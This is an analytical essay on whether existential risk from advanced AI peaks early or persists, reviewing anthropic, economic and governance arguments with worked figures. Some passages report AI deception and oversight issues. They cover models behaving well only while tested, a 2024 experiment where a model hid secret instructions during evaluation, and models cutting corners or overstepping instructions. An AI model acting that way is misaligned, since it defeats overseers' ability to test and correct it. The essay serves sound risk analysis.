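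In the two-world example, the chance of catastrophe is 33% within 20 years and 59% within 200, so more than half of the expected catastrophes come in the first tenth of the period. Precautions that end after those 20 years would still mostly delay catastrophe rather than prevent it. If people halve the hazard in both worlds for 20 years and then stop, the chance of catastrophe within 20 years drops from 33% to 20%, but the chance within 200 years drops only from 59.1% to 58.6%. In the dangerous world the hazard goes back to 5% a year, and a civilisation that would have failed in year 12 fails in year 35 instead.

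Suppose instead that there is only one world, and its hazard falls along the average curve because people find and repair defects. PTC's *Failure Rate Variation with Time*, a support page from an engineering software company, attributes the early fall in the bathtub curve to people fixing quality failures as they emerge. Without extra precautions, this world has the same chance of surviving to any date as the mixture of two worlds. But if people halve its hazard for the first 20 years, and repairs continue at the same pace, the chance of catastrophe within 200 years falls from 59% to 50%. The benefit lasts because a world that avoids an early catastrophe moves into a safer period.

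The expected hazard curve is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether surviving the first 20 years is enough. That depends on whether the world became safer during those years or surviving them only showed that it was already safe.

Precautions can even make the later record look worse. After 20 years at half the hazard, the chance of being in the dangerous world is 38%, compared with 27% without precautions, because more of the dangerous worlds have survived. When the precautions end, the average hazard is therefore 2.0% a year instead of 1.4%. Vaupel and Yashin give a medical version in which half the population is frail and half is robust. Doctors halve the death rate before age 24 and change nothing afterwards. With the paper's figures, the observed death rate just after 24 is about 5.7% a year, compared with 5.1% without the treatment, because more of the frail people are still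 alive. The doctors who treat older patients would seem to be doing worse, although nobody was worse off at any age.

Temporary precautions are still useful in a dangerous world if people use the time to repair it. If a repair in year 20 lowers the dangerous world's hazard to 0.1%, the 200-year chance of catastrophe is 44%. Adding the 20 years of precautions lowers that to 33%. The precautions alone barely reduce the 200-year risk, but they help when a lasting repair follows because more of the dangerous worlds survive long enough to be repaired.

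Researchers can find out which process is at work in machines. Proschan separated the records of individual aircraft, and Ord suggests inspecting each object closely or running repeated experiments on a single one. For a civilisation, the evidence has to come from its own history, such as records of which defects people found and whether the repairs worked.

### Can survivors learn from survival?

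All of these calculations treat survival as evidence of safety. Some philosophers object that human extinction would leave no one to observe it, so every observer looks back on a history without it, however high the risk was. In its strongest form, this objection would cancel the whole update in the two-world example. After a century, people would still have to estimate the hazard at 2.55% a year instead of 0.14%.

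*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gave the argument its standard form. Suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each million-year period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. A period ends with people alive and no eruption 50% of the time, and with people alive after an eruption 5% of the time. Survivors would therefore find an eruption in the past period only one time in 11, so the true chance is 5.5 times what the record suggests. The gap is larger for deadlier events. For events that would certainly kill everyone, the paper concludes that the historical record deserves no confidence. The paper deals mainly with natural dangers such as asteroids, and it says that deep history generally reveals little about dangers of human origin.

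Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out half of the evidence. Suppose survivors find two eruptions in 22 periods, a rate of one in 11. If they take their survival for granted, that record fits a true chance of one in two per period. But at that chance, humanity would survive all 22 periods only about once in 500,000 attempts, compared with about 15% of the time if the chance were one in 11. Long survival is therefore evidence for a lower rate, and Thomas shows that it exactly offsets the bias in the survivors' record, so the observed frequency is a reasonable estimate.

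The dispute is then about whether survivors may count their own existence as evidence. Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. She can clearly learn from the Earth's long survival that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows everything she knows about both planets. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect what they conclude about how often volcanoes erupt. He admits that one could challenge his assumption that Jill may reason about eruptions as she would about coin tosses. Eruptions affect how many people ever live, and under some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world, this means she may not treat them like coin tosses.

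*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) makes the same case with two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. Each player picks one at random and pulls the trigger, and those who survive choose a gun for a second round. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in 1,000. The choice would make no difference if players learned nothing from surviving the first round. This is a strong reply because it tests the reasoning by what happens to people who act on it.

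Crisford finds one case in which the anthropic shadow remains: there are a very large number of inhabited planets, and observers regard themselves as a random sample of only those living at exactly the same stage of their planet's history. Some observers would then reach that stage whatever the risk, so reaching it would be no evidence of safety. Crisford considers this choice of comparison group arbitrary. A wider group cancels the shadow again, but it also introduces a separate and disputed argument that humanity's future is probably short, because people would otherwise be unlikely to find themselves so early in it.

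Researchers who accept the selection effect can sometimes work around it. Thomas describes a 2005 study in which Max Tegmark and Bostrom estimated how often cosmic disasters destroy planets. They used the Earth's late formation as evidence, since frequent disasters would have left observers mostly on planets that formed early. They concluded, with 95% confidence, that such disasters are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart. Simply treating survival as evidence gives a limit of about 4.5 billion years. For advanced AI, there is no comparable evidence from other planets, so survivors would have to rely on their own history. Thomas and Crisford give good reasons to think they could learn from it.

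## The case that the danger peaks early and then falls

The hazard in a forecast can fall simply because people learn that their world was safe all along. Most people who expect a short dangerous period mean something stronger. They think the world itself will become safer, because people and their AI systems will remove the causes of the danger. Their argument has four premises:

1. The first advanced systems are the least understood, and people meet their defects before the methods for finding them have matured.
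2. Several decisions with lasting effects fall within a few years of the first advanced systems.
3. Aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals match those its developers intended, then suppresses later threats, including misaligned AI.
4. The resulting safety lasts.

Poorly understood systems and hurried decisions would explain why the hazard starts high, but not why it would later fall. Whether it falls depends on what aligned AI does next and how long the protection it provides lasts.

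### Defects that nobody yet knows how to find

A new kind of machine usually has design flaws that its makers discover by watching it fail. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives reasons to expect worse from advanced AI. Engineers run a training process that builds a modern AI system's network automatically, rather than designing the system part by part. They cannot explain why the network makes a given choice, so they look for defects mainly by testing how the system behaves.

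The MIRI researchers argue that such tests will miss the most dangerous defects. Many of the problems that matter in a superintelligence do not appear in systems too weak to do great harm, so burn-in cannot remove them and developers will have to solve them "on the first critical try". A capable system may also behave well only while it is being tested. They cite a 2024 experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which a model trained with secret instructions kept them hidden during evaluation.

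In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of online posts, Barnett objects that judging an action is usually easier than coming up with it. People should therefore be able to tell when an AI slightly smarter than themselves is acting badly, and correct it during training. They can then use that system to help align a slightly smarter one, and so on. On this view there is no critical first try, because each system is only a small step beyond one that people already trust.

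MIRI answers that training shapes what a system does without reliably shaping its goals. If one system in the chain has a hidden defect, it can't be relied on to examine the next one. The 2024 experiment could support either side. The model was bad at working out when to lie, which suggests that warning signs appear while systems are still harmless. MIRI instead concludes that clumsy early attempts lead observers to dismiss a behaviour that will become dangerous.

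If Barnett is right, the hazard starts lower but could still be front-loaded. MIRI's argument is about how high the hazard starts and gives little reason to expect it to fall. The researchers think AI without these defects is possible in principle, but they call that a long-term hope. The hazard can fall only if understanding improves faster than new generations of AI bring new kinds of defect.

### Decisions within a few years

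MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If current trends hold until AI research effort catches up, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI effort to be growing at least 25-fold a year by then. This is because the computing power available to run AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of computing power does about ten times as much work as it did the year before.

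To illustrate how speed affects decisions, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

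Compressing a century of progress into fewer years raises the hazard per year but does not in itself add to the total risk. The total rises only if people make worse decisions when they have less time. The hazard is front-loaded only if progress then slows, since another century of progress compressed in the same way would bring its own dangerous discoveries.

Hurried decisions matter most when nobody can reverse them. A government could train AI systems to hold its values permanently, which would let it outlast any human supporters who might have changed their minds. Two states could agree to a treaty that machines would keep enforcing even if both came to regret it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think whoever first settles another star system could probably defend it against later arrivals.

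Some of these problems, besides alignment, will arrive before superintelligence can help with them. For example, a group that seized a country with less advanced AI would also control the superintelligence that came later. The usual objection is that everything except alignment can wait. On this view, people could ask an aligned superintelligence to solve the other problems, which wouldn't matter if the first superintelligence were misaligned and took over. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, such as nanotechnology, which they expect late in the period of rapid progress.

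Some solutions are also available only early on. The United States and China could agree now that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will share the benefits, because both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign. Early rules can also last a long time. The last major agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect important new space agreements by about 2027.

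These examples show that some decisions cannot wait, but the harm from an early decision can come much later. If a group takes permanent control of the world in year three, the catastrophe happens that year. But if governments agree in year three to a weak treaty on autonomous weapons that doubles the chance of a fatal war in every later decade, the extra hazard belongs to those decades. If the objection were correct, the hazard would be more front-loaded, because almost everything would depend on whether the first superintelligence was aligned.

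### How aligned AI could suppress later threats

The researcher Carl Shulman gave a widely quoted list of reasons to expect the danger to fall. In 2022 he commented on *The discount rate is not zero*, an online essay arguing that the risk of catastrophe will never go away. He replied that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* reproduces his seven mechanisms:

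- Wealth and technology protect people from natural disasters.
- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation stop biological threats.
- Advanced technology protects neutral countries from the effects of a nuclear winter.
- Cheap local production lets economies regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space survive a disaster on Earth.
- Aligned AI blocks misaligned AI and many other threats.
- Advanced technology makes policies stable, for example by letting AI systems enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

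Some of these would remove very little of the danger. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, of which natural disasters contribute only one in 10,000. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* makes a similar point: settlements on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a machine that had taken control of all life on Earth. Of the items listed, aligned AI and stable policies matter most for AI hazard.

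A later reply in the same discussion, apparently also Shulman's, explains how aligned AI would block a rogue system. The first superintelligence could multiply explosively because the Solar System has enough unused resources for trillions of AI systems per person. Once aligned systems are using those resources, a rogue system has no room to grow and is vastly outnumbered. Wars between states would end by treaty, enforced by AI systems that the states had built and inspected together.

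Bostrom's version relies on a single power, sometimes called a singleton, that controls civilisation and can manage every existential risk. Rendall, in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, thinks a benign singleton could permanently end the other dangers. But a singleton has no rivals who might correct it, so a malign one would itself be an existential catastrophe. Shulman's treaties leave several states in place, although all of them would depend on the same kind of AI enforcement.

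Another participant in the discussion objected that aligned AI would have to stop attacks almost every time, and estimated the remaining risk of extinction from misaligned AI at 1% to 5% per century. A reply gave a figure of about one in a million. The table applies these figures to a world with a 20% risk of catastrophe in the first 20 years.

| Later risk per century | Share of 200-year hazard in first 20 years | Share of 10,000-year hazard in first 20 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
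|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 93% | 18% | 29% |
| 1 in a million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 80% |

So the hazard over 200 years is front-loaded even on the objector's figures. The two sides disagree about whether humanity has a good chance of lasting for thousands of years.

A more serious difficulty is that having more aligned systems than misaligned ones may not protect against every weapon. In *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Bernard (2023) notes that biological technology could come to favour attackers. One engineered disease might then cause a catastrophe, however many aligned systems opposed it. Preventing its release could require more surveillance than people would accept. Developers might also have to make AI less capable to keep it aligned, and competitors might refuse to do the same.

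Shulman argues that cheap detection and sterilisation would protect against biological attack even if attackers kept some advantage in designing diseases. Nobody yet knows whether future technology will make defence that cheap. The argument from superior numbers is stronger when a rogue AI has to gather resources before it can do harm.

### Whether the safety would last

Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches some stable arrangement. Suppose each year of the dangerous period brings a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 2% chance of reaching lasting safety. The chance that safety comes first is then two in three. But a permanent tyranny is also stable, and the technologies that would let a good treaty last forever would do the same for a bad government. If there is a further 1% chance each year of falling into such a tyranny, the chance of reaching safety falls to one in two.

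Safety could also be lost after it is achieved. Bernard mentions that someone might corrupt an aligned AI, or that its goals might drift away from people's. New technologies could bring unforeseen dangers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say that most future technologies might be ones nobody has imagined yet. Thorstad asked in an online comment what could justify expecting the hazard to fall if technology drives risk and is advancing rapidly.

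One reply is that safety need not be certain. Shulman puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe state above 50%, and points out that a 50% chance would be enough to make civilisation's life expectancy very long. He cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that the average of several possible discount rates approaches the lowest of them over long periods. The same effect made a mixture of constant hazards look front-loaded. Rendall thinks a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival is reasonable. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he answered that the figure was his subjective judgement.

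A small chance of lasting safety may be enough to make the future worth protecting, but it does not make the expected hazard front-loaded. Suppose again that the transition carries a 20% risk over 20 years, and that the hazard afterwards is either permanently zero or 1% a year. If the chance of lasting safety is 10%, only 14% of the hazard over 200 years falls in the first 20. If the chance is 50%, the share rises to 29%. It exceeds half only if the chance of lasting safety is above about 76%.

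### Bernard's 18 subpremises

Bernard doubts that the chance is anywhere near that high. He identifies 18 subpremises in the argument that we are in a time of perils that aligned AI will end, and discusses the uncertainty in each. He doesn't estimate their probabilities himself, but calculates that if all 18 are necessary and independent, and each is 75% likely, the chance that all are true is 0.56%. If each is 50% likely, the chance is 0.0004%. The table shows the same calculation for each part of the list.

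| Subpremises | Subject | All true, at 75% each | All true, at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Existential risk is high now | 18% | 1.6% |
| 7 to 11 | Aligned AI reduces the risk and keeps it low | 24% | 3.1% |
| 12 to 18 | The future is valuable, and ethics gives it great weight | 13% | 0.8% |

Bernard was examining whether reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable. The last seven claims matter for that question but have almost no bearing on the hazard curve. They include the claims that future animals will not live very bad lives and that value adds up across lives. The first six mainly affect how large the early hazard is, and five of them are claims from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about how AI could come to disempower humanity.

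The fall in hazard depends on the remaining five conditions. Aligned AI must be able to solve other existential risks, eliminate the risk from misaligned AI, and stay aligned indefinitely. Bad actors must never control AI that does what its developers want, and there must be no unknown dangers.

These five claims are not independent. Bernard accepts that an AI able to solve other existential risks would also be more likely to stop a misaligned AI. Suppose there is a 70% chance that aligned AI turns out to be very capable and reliable, and that each of the five is 95% likely if it does and 28% likely if it doesn't. Each is then still 75% likely overall, but the chance that all five are true is 54%, compared with 24% if they were independent. Bernard warns that his calculation may be an example of the "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone splits a claim into many steps and makes it look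 improbable by ignoring how the steps support one another.

Some of the subpremises are also stronger than the argument needs. Bernard agreed with a commenter that AI could produce a time of perils even if other existential risks were negligible. He also mentions ways for the danger to end without AI. Words such as "indefinitely" and "ever" set a higher standard than safeguards need to meet over 200 years. The argument could still hold if bad actors sometimes gained control of an AI and unknown dangers existed, as long as these and all other risks together caused an existential catastrophe less than about once in 800 years on average.

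A narrower version of Bernard's doubt still holds. The chance that all the necessary claims are true cannot exceed the chance that the least likely one is true, however closely the claims are linked. When a reader asked which claims he trusted least, Bernard named the claims that AI will be capable enough to drastically reduce the other risks and that it will stay aligned almost indefinitely. He found the claim that there are no unknown dangers the least plausible of all. Anyone who gives even a weakened version of that last claim a probability of 40% cannot consistently give lasting safety the 76% it needed in the example above.

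### Growing rich enough to be careful

The hazard could also fall without help from aligned AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that richer societies will choose to give up more consumption for safety, and that this can make existential risk rise and then fall. Economists call such a pattern a Kuznets curve, and have proposed one for pollution. In their model the hazard rate is

h = d·A^α·x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of potential consumption that people keep, and d sets the scale. Technology determines how much people could consume, so actual consumption is C = A·x. People give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection.

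The exponents have to satisfy three conditions. Because α is above zero, better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. Because β is above 1, each further sacrifice of consumption buys less safety than the one before. The third condition is that β is greater than α. Substituting C/A for x shows why this matters:

h = d·A^(α−β)·C^β

If people hold consumption constant and spend every gain from new technology on safety, the hazard falls as A grows. If β were no greater than α, they could avoid eventual catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero.

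How much safety people choose depends on another number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Each doubling of consumption divides the value of one more unit by 2^γ. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth more to them than extra safety, so they keep all of it and the hazard rises with technology. Beyond a certain level of wealth they begin to make sacrifices. If technology grows at rate g and γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls each year by

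g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

The total risk is then finite, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ equals 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, and if γ is below 1, it settles at a constant level. In either case, catastrophe is eventually certain. The difference arises because, when γ is above 1, consumption can improve life only up to a limit. Further consumption becomes almost worthless, while the future people could lose keeps its value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5, a central estimate from the economic literature.

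Technology must also keep advancing, or the hazard stays above zero permanently. If technology grows only as a power of time, t^k, then k must exceed (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1)), which is 5 for the values in the main example.

That example sets α = 1, β = 2 and growth at 2% a year, with a hazard of about 0.1% a year today. The hazard peaks around 2049, and the chance of never suffering a human-caused catastrophe is about 65%. If the hazard instead stayed at 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 5,000 years would be below 1%.

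But the hazard falls very slowly, by 0.4% a year in the long run, so it takes about 170 years to halve. About a tenth of the hazard over the next 200 years comes in the first 20, much the same as if the hazard stayed level. With these values, the model supports a time of perils lasting for centuries rather than a short, dangerous transition to advanced AI. Faster growth would shorten that period. If AI made technology grow ten times as fast, the hazard would eventually halve about every 17 years.

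MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that rising incomes lead societies to invest more in safety and make war less likely. They add that the benefit depends on societies capturing more of the wealth from advanced AI before the technology poses catastrophic risks. If the wealth arrives with the danger or after it, people have less chance to become careful in time.

### Thorstad's objections to the economic model

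Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but finds several faults in Aschenbrenner's earlier version, published in 2020. In that version, the hazard rises with consumption and falls with the output of a separate safety sector. Thorstad replies that people who fear rogue AI and engineered diseases blame technology rather than consumption. A society could consume very little and still build a dangerous machine.

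The revised model largely removes this objection, because the risk can still rise and then fall even though technology now raises the hazard directly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the case where the danger comes from developing new technologies, as it might with AI, rather than from having them. In that case too, the hazard rises and then falls if technology grows steadily and safety measures are effective enough.

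Thorstad's second objection is that safety research can create dangers. For example, people could use technology for deflecting asteroids to direct one towards the Earth. The revised model does not resolve this objection, because making β greater than α assumes that people can always turn technological progress into greater safety if they give up enough consumption. For AI, that would mean people could make ever more capable systems safe by spending more, which MIRI disputes.

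Thorstad also doubts that societies will spend as much on safety as they should. Safety is a global public good. Every country benefits from it whoever pays, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Short election cycles and the neglect of future generations reduce spending further. In the model, a single planner weighs the costs and benefits for everyone, and can bring the hazard down even while caring very little about the distant future. This partly answers the point about future generations, but not the point about countries leaving the cost to others, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their results depend on good policy.

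A rough calculation with their formulas shows how much this matters. Suppose the world consists of 20 equal countries that each choose their own policy. Each country bears the whole of its own sacrifice but counts only a twentieth of the benefit. With the values from the main example, countries begin to make sacrifices about a century later, and the hazard peaks at about 1.6% a year instead of 0.2%. The hazard still falls in the end, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe drops from 65% to about 3%.

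Thorstad considers arguments for the time of perils hypothesis from growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space, and concludes that the hypothesis lacks good support. He leaves aside the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage existential risks. Whether this argument succeeds, he says, depends on conceptual and empirical questions about AI that are hard to address in one paper. His conclusion therefore leaves open whether aligned AI would lower the hazard and keep it low.

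## The case that the danger persists or grows

Even if the first advanced AI is dangerous, most of the danger could come later. If a 20-year transition carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and the hazard afterward is 1% a year, 89% of the hazard over 200 years comes after year 20. A hazard of that size could remain because new generations of AI keep introducing new defects, or because people who would misuse dangerous tools can still get them. It could also rise as small harms add up or safeguards decay. The total hazard is the sum of the hazards from these four sources, so it approaches zero only if each of them does.

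### Every generation is a new system

Testing an AI system gives evidence about that system, but developers keep replacing it with a more capable one. If every generation brings new defects, humanity faces a series of transitions rather than one. Suppose each generation carries a 2% risk of existential catastrophe. The chance of surviving 50 generations is 0.98^50, or 36%. Now suppose the first generation carries a 10% risk, but developers learn enough from each generation to halve the risk of the next. The chance of survival then never falls below about 81%, however many generations follow.

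| Risk per generation | Survive 10 generations | Survive 50 | Survive any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% every time | 82% | 36% | 0% |
| 10%, then 10%/2, 10%/3, 10%/4 and so on | 74% | 63% | 0% |
| 10%, falling by a tenth each time | 51% | 36% | 36% |
| 10%, halving each time | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The outcome therefore depends on how fast the risk per generation falls. If it falls by only a tenth each time, the chance of surviving indefinitely is 36%, no better than the chance of surviving 50 generations at a steady 2% risk.

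Developers might also think they are learning faster than they are. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warn that safety methods could create a "false sense of security" if they work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones. The measured failure rate would then fall from one generation of systems to the next while the risk of catastrophe stayed the same or grew.

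Barak (2026), a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, is more hopeful in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He sees AI development as a continuous process in which each system helps build the next. He thinks misalignment will either grow or shrink during this process, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed exactly constant. He believes developers can make it shrink through investment and careful work, without new discoveries. His main evidence is that current models fail in ways related to the task they are given. A model may cut corners or overstep its instructions, but it rarely pretends to do one job while secretly pursuing another goal, so developers can use models to monitor one another. Barak accepts that this could change as models become more capable.

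His argument is a good reason to doubt the first row of the table, but it doesn't rule out the second, in which the risk shrinks every time but catastrophe is still certain eventually.

### Russian roulette

The series of risky generations would also end if people stopped building new ones. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, compares risky research to Russian roulette and works out when a society would stop playing. In his model, each generation of people lives for one period and inherits enough knowledge to consume an amount c. It can live on that, or it can do research. With probability 1 − π, research succeeds and raises consumption by a fraction g. With probability π, it kills them. If u is the value of being alive at a given level of consumption, and death has a value of zero, people do research when

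(1 − π) · u(c(1 + g)) > u(c)

The answer depends on how the value of life compares with consumption as people grow richer. Jones uses

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

where ū is a constant and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If γ is below 1 and ū is zero, the value of life rises only in step with consumption. A gamble that was worth taking once is then always worth taking. If γ is 1 or more, life becomes more and more valuable relative to consumption, and people eventually stop.

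Suppose each round of research raises consumption by half and carries a 1% risk of disaster. With γ = 2, ū = 5 and a starting consumption of 1, the first generation values its life at four times its consumption. The first five generations take the gamble, and the chance that all five succeed is 95%. The sixth refuses because it is 7.6 times as rich as the first and values life at 37 times its consumption. With γ = 0.5 and ū = 0, every generation gambles, and the chance of surviving 100 rounds is 37%.

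In an earlier draft of the paper, Jones (2010) considered a disaster that would end civilisation. In that version, people choose how fast to grow, and faster growth brings more risk. When γ is below 1, growth continues until disaster strikes "with probability one". Otherwise, society stops growing and, if disaster has not yet struck, survives forever. Both versions of the paper also contain a fuller model, in which some research saves lives. People then shift effort towards safety, which might slow growth from 4% a year to 1%, but growth never stops.

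Most estimates put γ above 1, which suggests that a society choosing for itself would eventually stop taking the risk. But *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) points out that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the decision. They may be unusually willing to take risks, or feel that their rivals leave them no choice. The risk-taking could then continue long after most people wanted it to stop.

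### Dangerous tools in many hands

Even if every developer aligned its AI successfully and then stopped building new generations, people could still misuse the systems that already existed. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it gives to whoever uses it, whether or not the AI escapes human control. His argument has four steps:

1. A deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern materials and medicine, and also to nuclear weapons.
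2. Some cheap, easily made technology may be able to kill most of humanity. Bostrom calls this possibility the vulnerable world hypothesis.
3. AI that reveals such technology will spread. Armed forces and some open-source groups will want systems without restrictions, and the methods that make a model safe can also make it less safe. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent.
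4. A few people will want to use it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. According to one historian, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks had limited success, though they killed dozens. Nielsen considers Aum more competent than many other groups with apocalyptic aims, and AI could supply the competence that the others lack.

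The yearly hazard is the number of groups with the means to cause an existential catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that each one tries and succeeds in a given year. With 1,000 such groups and a one-in-a-million chance for each, the hazard is 0.1% a year, and it stays there for as long as the tools remain available. If falling costs double the number of groups every decade, the hazard reaches 1.6% a year after 40 years.

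The second step is the most open to doubt. If no cheap technology can end civilisation, the hazard from this source is close to zero, however many people have powerful AI. A long period of survival would be some evidence that people do not already have such a technology, but much weaker evidence about the technologies they discover next.

Nielsen thinks the best reply is that people will protect themselves in other ways. With AI's help, they can control laboratory equipment, screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences and use the police and intelligence services. He accepts that dealing with problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions and expects it to work for AI in the short term. But he doubts that it will keep working, because institutions need time to adapt and new weapons can arrive suddenly. For example, Admiral William Leahy, a senior military adviser who had taught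 physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Barak thinks AI will help defenders more than attackers in computer security, because it makes fixing software cheap and could give a small hospital the equivalent of a round-the-clock security team. He is less sure about biological weapons. He sees a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions mainly as a way to gain time for better virus detection, faster vaccines and stricter screening.

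If the number of capable groups doubles every decade, defences have to halve each group's chance of success every decade just to keep the hazard level. Nielsen thinks it would be foolish to assume that governance will improve fast enough, though he notes that it has before. Someone in 5000 BCE, told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, would have expected ruin, but people developed the rule of law and democracy.

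### Harms that add up

Nielsen's examples are sudden disasters. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls such risks "decisive" and contrasts them with "accumulative" risks, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes permanent collapse. For this to happen, AI systems must cause local damage, the damage must spread between connected parts of society, the effects must reinforce one another, and society must cross a threshold beyond which it can't recover.

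Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has destroyed trust in the news, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. A healthier society might have survived the blackout, but in this one markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other drift into war.

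*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process, in which people could lose influence without any single decisive event. Governments and markets serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy and wages are about 60%. Governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. As AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to serve human interests. States that rely on oil revenue rather than taxes already tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Competition drives the change, because firms and governments that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't.

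Using one institution to correct another could make citizens politically weaker. For example, the state could tax AI companies and pay an income to people who had lost their jobs. This would solve an economic problem, but Kulveit and colleagues note that those people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

This process becomes an existential catastrophe only if people cannot reverse it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress that people must both hand decisions to AI and lose the ability to take them back, and that each step towards that point needs its own evidence. Kasirzadeh's scenario is weakest on irreversibility. She answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity losing its future by saying that the modern world is far more interconnected. Interconnection explains why a collapse would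 spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild.

### Why a quiet start would tell us little

If harm accumulates towards a threshold, decades without a catastrophe are almost no evidence of safety. Suppose society starts with 100 units of resilience and suffers about one shock a year. The chance that a shock exceeds x units is e^(−x/10), and a shock larger than the remaining resilience causes a permanent collapse. Either resilience stays at 100 or AI wears it down by one unit a year, and an observer initially thinks the two equally likely.

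| Year | Yearly hazard if resilience erodes | Chance of surviving to that year if it erodes | Probability that it is eroding, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 99.7% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 94% | 48% |
| 80 | 14% | 26% | 21% |

After 50 quiet years, the observer has learned almost nothing about whether resilience is eroding, but if it is, the chance of collapse in the next 30 years is 72%. In the earlier example of two worlds with constant hazards, 50 years of survival cut the probability of being in the dangerous world from 50% to 8%, because that world was dangerous from the start.

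The observer would do much better to measure resilience directly. That may be difficult. Kulveit and colleagues expect rapid growth and apparent prosperity to hide the loss of human influence. They suggest tracking the share of economic output that AI produces and the share of major business decisions made mainly by AI systems.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the best reply to both. He argues that both accounts include feedback that makes the harm worse but leave out feedback that would limit it, such as strikes, protests, political movements and refusal to use the technology. People respond to what they think is happening, and they are unlikely to let a catastrophe develop without resisting. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, but in her account they never reverse the overall trend.

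Resistance is most likely to work early. A strike is powerful when an employer needs workers, and a revolt is dangerous to a government whose soldiers might join it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI removes both kinds of pressure, so people who wait until the harm is obvious may have little power left. Jedlička thinks the worst disruption may come from conflict over AI that people believe is about to arrive, in which case some of the danger would come before the transition rather than long after it.

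### Safeguards that decay

The closest counterpart to a machine wearing out is deterioration in the people and institutions that keep AI safe. Once firms expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train people to do it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", and it can begin before the AI is good enough to do the work. After a few decades, there may be few people left who could check the AI's work or manage without it. Officials who want to review an AI system's decision may then have to rely on another AI system.

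Oversight that stays the same can also become inadequate as AI grows more capable. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. They add that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have started out much stronger than needed.

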